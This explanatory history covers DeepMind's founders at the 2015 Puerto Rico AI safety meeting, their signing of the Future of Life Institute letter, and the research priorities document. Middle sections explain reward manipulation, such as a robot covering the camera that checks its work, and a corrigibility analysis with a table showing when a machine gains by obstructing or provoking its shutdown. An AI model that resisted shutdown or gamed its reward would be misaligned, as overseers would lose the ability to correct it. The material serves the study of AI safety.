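# DeepMind at the 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference and its signing of the Future of Life Institute's open letter

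## DeepMind's part in the San Juan meeting of January 2015

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and sold to Google in January 2014. The three founders helped organise and took part in "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a closed meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit less than a year old, hosted AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers, along with several people who had warned for years that AI might end in disaster. DeepMind's founders also signed an open letter that came out of the same effort and called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".

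The founders came to AI from different backgrounds. According to the Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and a video game designer before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Legg had done his doctoral research on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Suleyman had co-founded a conflict resolution firm. They set out to build human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens with Hassabis, aged 34, on a stage beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010, explaining different approaches to building it.

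DeepMind sold itself to Google largely because it needed money and computers. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, he had little enthusiasm for joining Google but disliked the time that fundraising took, and Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Facebook made a higher offer, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it and failed.

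### The argument over AI risk in 2014

In the year of the sale, long-term risk from AI went from a specialist worry to a public one. Long-term risk means the risk of severe harm from future AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks. It is separate from job losses, accidents with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which the San Juan programme also covered. One much-debated route to long-term harm is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system rapidly and continually improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. A system good enough at AI research could build a version of itself that was better at the research, and that version could repeat the process. A person can take long-term risk seriously and still think an intelligence explosion unlikely, since a machine that stayed near human level might do great damage if people lost control of it.

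In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about these dangers. That year Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on whether anyone can, a passage that the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* reproduces. Musk was blunter, telling an audience at MIT on 24 October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", as Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype* records.

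Some of Musk's worry may have come from DeepMind. In Readly's *The control key* (2023), Hassabis recalls visiting Musk's rocket factory after the two had met at a conference in 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. By this account, given a decade later, Hassabis was warning about AI well before such warnings were common.

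### How the safety argument came in through the investors

In a talk in San Juan on the Sunday afternoon, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave the fullest account of how people pressed the case for safety on DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute later posted the text. Tallinn had come across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2007 or 2008. In March 2009 the two men talked for four hours in a roadside café in California. Yudkowsky's main claim was that if people build very capable AI without special care, the default outcome is not good. Tallinn left persuaded that this claim deserved serious attention.

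Tallinn's version of the argument starts from the fact, familiar to every programmer, that a computer does exactly what its instructions specify and almost never what the programmer wanted. He borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A self-driving car programmed to get from A to B as quickly as possible will deliver its passengers covered in vomit and pursued by police helicopters. A rule about speed limits does not help much, because the car can still accelerate and brake as violently as its machinery allows. If harsher braking saves even a fraction of a second, and nothing in the goal counts against it, a system that optimises hard enough will brake as harshly as it can. The same applies to any other variable that the goal leaves free, and a more capable system can control more of them. Tallinn concluded that capability and constraint have to advance together.

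The argument shows how a badly specified goal goes wrong, but not how often that would happen or that engineers would fail to catch it. Programmers would naturally reply that they can always stop a program and debug it. Tallinn mentioned this intuition as one that makes superintelligent AI harder to discuss with them, but he did not rebut it.

Having accepted the argument, Tallinn looked for ways to get influential people to listen. To give it respectable backing, he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He also approached companies directly. In early 2011 he introduced himself to Hassabis after hearing him present his research at a conference. The conversation led to an investment and then to a seat on DeepMind's board, where Tallinn said he promoted safety concerns together with Luke Nosek,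 who represented the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He said he invested in AI start-ups so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about safety to anyone who would listen. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* also describes him as an early backer and board member. He had missed the first funding round and his stake was small, about 1 per cent by his own later estimate, so any influence he had came from his presence at the company.

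Tallinn remembered one lunch in particular, when Hassabis showed him "something cool" on an iPad. It was a video of DeepMind's AI playing Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The system had learned to send the ball behind the wall. As a technologist, Tallinn marvelled at it. He also thought it was a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with the sudden appearance of an intellectual capability that nobody had expected.

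Tallinn's talk is good evidence that he and Nosek, both investors in DeepMind, kept their concerns in front of its founders, but weaker evidence that the founders first got those concerns from them. Tallinn told his audience that the concerns "did indeed resonate" with the DeepMind team. Hassabis's warning to Musk in 2012, a year or so after Tallinn's approach, could reflect the investors' influence, but it fits equally well with Hassabis having held the view already. Legg had been studying superintelligent machines as a doctoral student, before DeepMind existed.

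### The meeting

Tallinn was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, which began work in March 2014. The others were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher in developmental psychology; and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard and later a research scientist at DeepMind. The institute's short notice *AI conference* (2015) records that the San Juan meeting was its first conference.

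In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, Tegmark called the conversation at that time "completely dysfunctional". Outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom voiced fears, while researchers in the field either gave the matter no thought or worried that the complaints would hurt their funding. The two groups hardly spoke, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. Tegmark tried to end this standoff with a January meeting by the beach. His invitation paired a photograph of a man digging his car out of three feet of snow with one of the shore by the hotel. In his book *Life 3.0*, as quoted by SuperSummary, he wrote that the aim was to move the discussion "from worrying to working", meaning from arguments about how worried to be to research projects that people could start at once.

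The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the main record of the event, credits Tallinn, the institute and CSER with money and organisational support. An account carried that month by CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, credits the funding to Tallinn alone. By both accounts, Tallinn, who had made the case for AI safety to DeepMind's founders, paid for at least part of a meeting that they were helping to plan.

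The programme had four themes, each with a review talk on the first morning and then a three-hour session of its own:

- the economic impact of AI, and how to gain from it without wrecking the labour market
- how and when people might create human-level AI
- the intelligence explosion, under the heading "science or fiction?"
- law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars and the legal framework for military systems

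A typical session had a few twenty-minute talks, followed by short opening remarks from a panel and then a general discussion. Long afternoon breaks on the beach left time for the informal conversation Tegmark wanted. Only two of the four themes dealt with AI at or beyond human level, and economists came to talk about jobs, so attending did not by itself show that someone was worried about long-term risk.

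The institute kept the press out and invoked the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets participants repeat what they heard if they do not reveal who said it. The institute's wording was stricter: "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission".

### What DeepMind's people did there

DeepMind's three founders all sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee, more than from any other organisation. Google, which by then owned DeepMind, also had a seat, held by its director of research, Peter Norvig, bringing the company's total to four. The other members were Tegmark, Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and the computer scientists Francesca Rossi, Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan.

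The institute published no account of what the committee did. A committee of this kind normally chooses the topics and speakers, and a separate group of seven local organisers, none from DeepMind, handled the practical work. Committee members did not necessarily attend. Horvitz and Norvig are missing from both the booklet of biographies and the names under the group photograph, while Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman appear in both.

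Hassabis spoke on the Sunday morning in the session on how and when human-level AI might arrive. The other speakers were Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers limited the session to whether human-level AI would happen, by what route and how soon. They left its consequences, the question of whether machines would have goals, and ethics until the afternoon. Hassabis's slot was therefore about building human-level AI rather than its dangers.

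Legg, the DeepMind founder who had studied superintelligent machines for his doctorate, was a panellist that afternoon in the session on the intelligence explosion. It covered the likely outcomes, what people could do in advance to improve them, whether people could contain a superintelligent system, and whether "friendly AI", meaning AI with reliably benign goals, was feasible. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks. Legg shared the panel with Shanahan, Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay on the coming "technological singularity" had done much to popularise the idea. Of all the sessions, this one was the most closely concerned with long-term risk, but panellists prepared only a few introductory remarks.

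The programme lists no talk or panel for Suleyman, although its lists of panellists are introduced with the word "include" and may be incomplete. Laurent Orseau, a research scientist at DeepMind since September 2014, also attended; his biography gives his goal as a practical theory of artificial general intelligence. Google sent more people than DeepMind did. Kent Walker, its general counsel, sat on the law and ethics panel on the Monday. The booklet also has entries for the AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and for four other Google employees, including Charina Choi, who was working on the company's vision and strategy for AI, and Betsy Masiello, a senior manager in public policy. The presence of a general counsel and a policy manager suggests that Google was interested in the legal and political side of the event.

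Sean Legassick, who is in the group photograph, may already have joined DeepMind by the time of the meeting, or may have attended in some other capacity. By October 2017 he was writing on DeepMind's behalf, as co-author of *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017). His entry in the 2015 booklet covers his career in software and web trading platforms and mentions no post at DeepMind, but Legg's entry does not mention DeepMind either, so the omission does not settle the question. DeepMind had four people in San Juan, possibly five.

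Speaking from the stage, Tallinn cited the conference itself as evidence that safety concerns had taken hold at DeepMind, "given how instrumental deepmind has been in organising it". He was well placed to know, but he was also an interested witness. He had invested in the company and sat on its board, had co-founded the host institute, and was helping to pay for the event. His remark, made with DeepMind's founders among the guests, also implied that his strategy of investing in order to be heard had worked. The founders' three committee seats give his claim some support, but he did not describe what they had done with them, and no one else has described it in any detail.

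### What stayed in the room

The institute posted slides for thirteen of the seventeen talks on its programme. The four without slides are those by Hassabis, Musk, the law professor Ryan Calo and the former regulator David Vladeck, so the absence of Hassabis's has little significance, but it leaves the one formal talk by a DeepMind founder without a public text. The closest substitute is *General Purpose Learning Machines*, an essay of the same year by Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015). They denied that human-level AI was just around the corner and thought that the remaining problems would take a generation of talented researchers. It is not known whether Hassabis gave the same estimate in San Juan.

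In an essay for Edge, Tegmark wrote that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of machines reaching human-level ability on all cognitive tasks "during our lifetime" above 50 per cent. He gave no count or names, so it is unclear whether anyone from DeepMind held this view. He added that the researchers laughed hard at the claim that people who worry about AI do not understand how computers work.

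Later accounts add almost nothing about DeepMind in particular. Wired's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), published within weeks, opened with Musk taking the stage to discuss an intelligence explosion. In the podcast, Bostrom listed DeepMind's founders among the leading figures who came but said nothing more about them. The same episode moves from San Juan to a promise by AI developers to avoid racing one another, but the text Tegmark read out in the episode belongs to the Asilomar principles, which came from a 2017 conference. There is no record of DeepMind's founders making such a promise in Puerto Rico.

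Musk was still bitter about his failed bid for DeepMind a year later, at about the time of the San Juan meeting, according to a passage from Mallaby's biography that the *Book review* quotes. He and Hassabis spoke in consecutive sessions at the weekend meeting.

Many in the audience had already signed the open letter when Tallinn spoke on the Sunday, and he thanked them for it. He counted DeepMind among the signatories.

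## What the letter and its research priorities ask for

Many of Tallinn's listeners had already signed the letter, which the Future of Life Institute published under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It is four paragraphs long, and half of it is about how well AI research is going. According to its opening, the field had concentrated for some twenty years on intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive an environment and act in it. That work had led to progress in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and self-driving cars. Once such a technology has a market, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvements.

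The signatories argued that AI's effect on society would probably grow. They thought the benefits could be huge, since everything civilisation offers comes from human intelligence, and they called an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They therefore thought it worth studying how to get those benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Researchers had so far worked mostly on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

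That line covers both a spam filter that deletes a job offer and a superintelligent machine that nobody can switch off. But the letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or human-level AI. Its strongest word for harm is "pitfalls", and it gives no examples. It alludes to long-term risk only by naming an earlier study, the "Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures". It contains no limits on what anyone may build and no request for a pledge from any company. The signatories "believe" that the research matters and "recommend" more of it, but they don't name anyone who should do it or pay for it.

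Some reporters still read the letter as a pledge. Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015) said that it "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress in the field". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked such coverage and called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". Bart Selman, who had contributed to the text, told the magazine that the letter's purpose was to calm fears of an AI takeover and raise more immediate problems, such as a mortgage lender's software illegally searching through an applicant's data.

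Selman's account may not hold for everyone behind the letter. The magazine soon added an update saying that Musk had announced $10 million for research, to be administered by the institute, and had spoken of outcomes civilisation might not recover from. The writer admitted underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) described the institute as a group "seeking to lessen existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival or its long-term future. The letter was mild enough to be signed both by people who shared that aim and by people who thought the press had exaggerated the danger.

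### Who signed it, and when

Signing had begun by 4 January, the day of Tallinn's talk. The letter became public on Sunday 11 January, when the institute announced it in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). Some accounts give 12 January, when much of the press reported it. The institute's current page shows 28 October 2015, which cannot be the original date.

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted just over 70 signatories on 11 January, including DeepMind's three founders and Laurent Orseau. The founders therefore signed before the letter drew any public attention. Hundreds of people had signed by 14 January and thousands by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's page now gives two totals, "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 at the top.

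The same page lists prominent signatories, including seven people from DeepMind: Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Orseau, Dominik Grewe, Trevor Back and Tom Schaul. The list is only a selection, so more people from DeepMind may have signed. It has no entry for DeepMind as a company.

*AI Magazine*, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue. The journal's website tells readers to cite *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as the work of ten people, with DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, sixth, seventh and eighth. Those ten are the first ten names on the list of signatories, in the same order, so a quirk of cataloguing has made the founders look like authors. Tegmark, the letter's contact for questions, is not one of the ten.

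The DeepMind founders appear high on the list of signatories, probably more because of their standing in the field than because they signed quickly. An editor's note in the printed version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), describes the list as the earliest signatories in the order they signed. This is hard to take literally because leading AI researchers come first, philosophers and physicists come later, and Tegmark and most of his co-founders are near the end.

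### The four problems

The priorities document that accompanied the letter contains the detail. According to a footnote in the 23 January version, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted it, with major input from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah. The footnote also lists seventeen other people who gave feedback, including Hassabis but not Legg or Suleyman. Hassabis's only known contribution is his feedback on a draft, and nobody has published what he suggested.

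In that version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, began with economics, law and ethics. They asked which jobs machines would take over first, and whether a precise definition of an autonomous weapon was possible. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they wrote, the makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They then divided the technical work into four problems:

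- **Verification:** does the system meet its formal requirements? ("Did I build the system right?")
- **Validity:** are those requirements the ones people actually want met? ("Did I build the right system?")
- **Security:** can outsiders manipulate the system?
- **Control:** can people still correct the system once it is running? ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?")

Each problem appears twice, once for the systems of the near future and once for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks.

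Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement. Engineers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking its code mathematically against a specification. An AI system such as a robot is harder to verify because its designers only partly know the environment it works in. A proof about it has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements", and the real environment may not satisfy the assumptions.

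In the long-term version, the system may rewrite itself, perhaps many times, and would need some assurance that each successor was sound. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits how far formal proof can provide this, because a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that relies only on what it can prove therefore cannot fully verify a successor that reasons by the same rules. Russell and his co-authors did not know whether anyone could get around this.

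Validity concerns whether a system has been given the right requirement. The research priorities document uses an example from the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Suppose the room holds 100 grams of dirt. A robot that cleans the floor and stops scores 100. A robot that tips the dirt out and collects it again scores 200, then 300, and so on without limit, while the floor keeps getting dirty. Verification would not catch this problem, because the robot meets its requirement exactly.

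The fix is to reward a clean floor instead of collected dirt. But nobody can prove that the new requirement is right, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also warned that very capable systems might manipulate their rewards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, which stands in for the task its designers care about. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt exploits a badly chosen measure. A more sophisticated machine might interfere with the measuring itself, for instance by covering the camera that checks whether the floor is clean. The paper compared this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. One remedy it proposed was to have machines infer what people value from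 their behavior instead of working from a written goal.

Near-term security is largely ordinary computer security, applied to systems where a breach would do more harm. Long-term security also includes defence against the AI itself. If the problems of validity and control remain unsolved, researchers may need "containers" that prevent a system from doing damage outside them.

### Control and corrigibility

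Near-term control is about keeping a person in charge of a vehicle or a weapon, for example by designing a safe handover between an automated car and its driver. The long-term problem is that a machine might have a reason to prevent people from correcting it. If a system chooses whatever actions best complete its task, and being switched off would leave the task unfinished, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without any fear of death or hostility to people. Russell and his co-authors called systems that do not behave this way "corrigible", a term they took from a paper due at a workshop in Texas later that month.

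*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what a corrigible system must do. It must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive its programmers. It should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault. Any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

The paper then tries to write a goal that produces a small part of this, obedience to a shutdown button. The natural attempt gives the machine one score for doing its task if nobody presses the button, and another for shutting down if somebody does. The paper proves that this goes wrong if the shutdown score is too low or too high.

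Invented numbers show why. Say the task is worth 10 points and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. At a cost of 1 point from the task, the machine can cut that chance to 10 per cent by obstructing the button, or raise it to 90 per cent by behaving alarmingly. Its expected scores are then:

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Obstruct the button | Provoke a press |
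|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the task is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 2, the machine scores highest by preventing the shutdown. If shutting down is worth 20, it scores highest by frightening its programmers into pressing the shutdown button. If both are worth 10, it has nothing to gain by interfering.

Even this balance solves only part of the problem, because a machine that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions and called the problem "wide-open". In the priorities document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were more hopeful, describing work on corrigibility as "tractable and useful". Researchers at DeepMind later studied a related problem, how to interrupt a learning system safely.

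### The insurance argument

No system in January 2015 came close to human level, so Russell and his co-authors had to explain why anyone should work on these long-term problems yet. They argued that the chance of researchers building human-level AI in the foreseeable future is not negligible, that early research would help to make such systems safe, and that this research costs little. They concluded that the research is worth doing even if the chance is small, "just as a modest investment in home insurance is justified" by a small chance of fire.

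The comparison hides a fourth premise. A house fire is bad by definition, but human-level AI is what many in the field hope to achieve. The argument also needs some chance that it would turn out badly. Written out, the research is worth its cost C if

p × q × r × L > C

where p is the chance that human-level AI arrives, q the chance that it then causes a disaster unless someone does the research, r the share of that danger the research would remove, and L the size of the loss. The authors argued directly for p. For q, the reader has to rely on their points about shutdown and reward manipulation, which show how a disaster could happen but not how likely it is.

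"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites two famous mistakes as evidence that the probability of human-level AI is not negligible. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and the Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Both examples show that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but many optimistic forecasts have also failed, including a long series about AI. Still, a sceptic could reject the premise only by being confident that human-level AI was out of reach, and few researchers were.

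The most serious doubts came from the panel that the letter cites as a precedent, which AAAI convened in 2008 with Eric Horvitz and Selman as chairs. The priorities document quotes the panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", followed by an ellipsis and the panel's support for more research. The ellipsis omits that the panel was also sceptical "about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", which appears in its interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

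The cut matters because the quotation appears in the part of the document about keeping control. The panel was skeptical about q at least as much as p. Its members also wanted to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to turn attention back to shorter-term problems. There is no sign that Russell and his co-authors were hiding this from the panel, since both chairs gave feedback on the document and signed the letter. Eight of the 25 panellists AAAI lists, including the chairs, are among the letter's prominent signatories.

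The insurance argument still applies despite the panel's scepticism, because the panel considered a loss of control improbable, not impossible. The panel itself favoured research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which shows that leading researchers could support such work without expecting a loss of control.

The premise that early research would help is harder to judge. Selman told Popular Science that superintelligence was a job for "a few people", who would first have to define the problem. The results in the corrigibility paper concern idealised machines that maximise an explicit score, and in 2015 nobody knew whether human-level AI would resemble them. But Russell and Tegmark (2015) argued in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so it was prudent to start at once. The agenda's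 work on verification and security would also be useful even if human-level AI never came, though the usefulness of its corrigibility research depends far more on what future systems are like.

The proposal's cost was easy to justify as long as it only called for funding research. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reported that Musk gave $10 million. If p and q were each one in ten and the research removed a hundredth of the danger, the gift would be worthwhile for any potential loss above $100 billion, and a catastrophe on the scale Musk described would cost far more.

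The research might also give a company reason to abandon a project. Soares and colleagues wrote that failure to make an AI system corrigible seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project". For a company trying to build human-level AI, that would be a large loss. The insurance argument supports funding the research, but a decision to abandon a project would need a much stronger case, with real estimates of p and q. Neither the letter nor the priorities document asks anyone to agree to give up a project if corrigibility research fails.

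### The charge of being "anti-AI"

Even this modest request met hostility. By 29 January 2015 people were already talking of an "anti-AI" movement. The phrase appears in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015), a notice about a Brown University computer scientist who dismissed enslavement by machines as "purely science fiction". The charge does not appear in the January version of the priorities document, but Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) had answered it in the conclusion by the winter, when they published the document in *AI Magazine*. They "vigorously" disputed critics' description of the agenda and the concerns behind it as anti-AI. They wrote that AI would affect society more as it became more capable, and that researchers had a duty to make sure the effect was good.

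In December the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, nominated "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" for its Luddite award, a mock prize for enemies of innovation (ITIF, 2015). International Business Times quoted its complaint that doomsday scenarios make it harder for the public and policymakers to support funding for AI research.

Russell and Tegmark answered three days later. They wrote that they wanted to keep AI research going by keeping AI beneficial, and noted that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda. That is a good answer to the charge of Luddism, though it does not prove that the dangers are real. They had the better evidence on funding, since investment in AI had reached record levels during the two years in which the debate intensified. They also argued that failing to work out how to control AI might itself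 slow the field down, because local failures could reduce public confidence.

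## Whether the signatures showed a belief in long-term risk

Someone who signed a letter this mild might have meant only that research on making AI robust and beneficial is worth doing. People often take the signatures to mean that the signatories also thought advanced AI could be catastrophic, or even that the danger was near. But a person can want safer self-driving cars without thinking about extinction, and can expect human-level AI to be very dangerous but still a century away.

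The letter's wording is evidence only that the signatories believed the research was worth doing. They called it "both important and timely", citing recent progress in AI rather than warning that time was short. Russell and his co-authors made a stronger claim in the priorities document, because their insurance argument requires some chance of disaster. But that chance could be small, and they gave no date.

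### How much a signature reveals

A signature is evidence of worry about long-term risk only to the extent that worried people were more likely to sign than unworried people. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 200 AI leaders are worried, and that 95 per cent of the worried leaders and 80 per cent of the unworried ones would sign a mild letter. Of the 175 signatories, 95 would be worried, so learning that someone signed would raise the probability that they are worried from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent.

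If the text were blunter, so that 80 per cent of the worried and 20 per cent of the unworried would sign, 80 of the 100 signatories would be worried. A signature would then raise the probability that the person was worried to 80 per cent.

With the mild letter, a refusal would be much stronger evidence than a signature. Only 25 of the 200 leaders refuse, and 5 of those are worried, so a refusal lowers the probability that a leader is worried from 50 per cent to 20.

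Nobody knows the signing rate among unworried leaders, because the institute published no list of people who declined. But some prominent sceptics signed. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had written a month earlier that expecting AI to act for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations, according to UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He later argued that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat, and MIT Technology Review published a reply headlined *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Selman told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

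Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed in 2015. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), in The New York Times, reported that LeCun had not signed it on the day it came out. About two weeks later, Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that he had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". His case is weaker evidence than Etzioni's, because he could have changed his mind in eight years. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, signed both texts but had only recently become so alarmed.

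Researchers also had a reason to sign that was unrelated to fear. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, told Popular Science that they wanted to show that "the AI research community is a community of responsible people". With the president of AAAI, Google's director of research and a vice-president of IBM among the signatories, the head of an AI laboratory would have needed a reason not to sign.

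What DeepMind's founders said about the risk is better evidence of their beliefs than their signatures.

### Legg's answers in 2011

The clearest early statement by any of the founders is an email interview that Legg gave in 2011 to LessWrong, a blogging site where many readers took AI risk seriously. Assuming no global catastrophe, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050.

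The interviewer asked how likely it was that badly built AI would lead to human extinction. Legg said it depended on the period. For extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate". These figures assumed that the AI was badly built, so they were not his estimate of the overall chance of extinction. When asked to compare AI with other threats to humanity's survival, Legg called it "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

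He was less sure about an intelligence explosion. He expected the human team behind the first human-level system to make it significantly superhuman, after which the machine would probably begin to improve itself. He did not know how fast that would go, writing that it "could be very fast, could be impossible". Each extra gain in intelligence might need so much more computing power that progress stalled.

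Legg may have had some reason to sound worried, because DeepMind was a young company that needed money and Tallinn, who became an investor that year, cared a great deal about safety. But several of his answers were not what a safety-minded investor would have wanted to hear. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build human-level AI, he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He thought purely abstract analysis would be "very shaky" because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how such a system would work. He wanted much more money for reducing the risk, but warned that money alone might make things worse.

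That answer helps explain how Legg could rank AI as the greatest risk of the century and still work on building it. If nobody can make a system safe without understanding how it works, then AI research is also a step towards safety. One objection is that people can study a design and check that it is safe without building the finished machine.

Legg told TIME that he first made the 2028 forecast more than two decades ago. He also said he often talked to people about how soon human-level AI might come and what risks it might pose, to see how they reacted, because many "found that sort of thing completely bonkers".

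Legg's 2015 signature therefore adds almost no evidence that he was worried. If other evidence already made this 80 per cent likely, a signature on the mild letter in the invented example would raise the probability to about 83 per cent.

### The founders' joint essay

Hassabis and his two co-founders wrote their 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine that had asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. They wrote that they had for years been "standing up for the idea" that the safety and ethics of AI deserve very serious thought. They also distanced themselves from the previous year's alarm, connecting the "doomsday images" in the media with Hollywood and writing that "the reality is not so extreme".

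The founders denied that human-level AI was near. They expected it to take a generation of work, which they wrote would leave time to deal with "the many subtle safety and ethical questions that will arise". They clearly thought safety research worth doing, but they did not say in the essay whether human-level AI might be catastrophic, or mention extinction or loss of control.

The essay's timescale is hard to reconcile with Legg's earlier forecast. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, but in 2011 Legg had given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, only 13 years after the essay. He had either become more cautious since then or put his name to a longer forecast than his own.

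After DeepMind's sale to Google, Hassabis told a news conference that "we're many, many decades away" from any technology "that we need to worry about", but that it was good to start the conversation, according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. In late 2015 he again said human-level AI was "many decades away", according to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*

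These statements calmed people, and they may have been sincere, since many researchers at the time expected human-level AI to take that long. In 2011 Legg had said that awareness of AI risk was too low, but that raising it could be "a double edged sword", because companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and begin an arms race. There is no evidence that this concern shaped what the founders said in 2015, but it does show that someone worried about the risk could have had a safety reason for speaking calmly.

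### Suleyman's "real distraction"

Suleyman was much more dismissive in public. On 5 June 2015, five months after the letter, he spoke in London at an event that Business Insider's *Google* identifies as Bloomberg's AI2015 conference. The fullest account, Amir Mizroch's Wall Street Journal report *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (2015), quotes him as saying, "On existential risk, our perspective is that it's become a real distraction". He added that it drew attention away from "the core ethics and safety issues" and had overshadowed the debate.

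Mizroch's opening made this sound harsher than it was. He wrote that Google's AI researchers considered anyone talking about how AI will destroy us all to be "preposterous". In the quotation further down, Suleyman applied the word to spending time on "consciousness and robot rights". That is a different subject, since an AI system could do catastrophic damage without being conscious or having rights.

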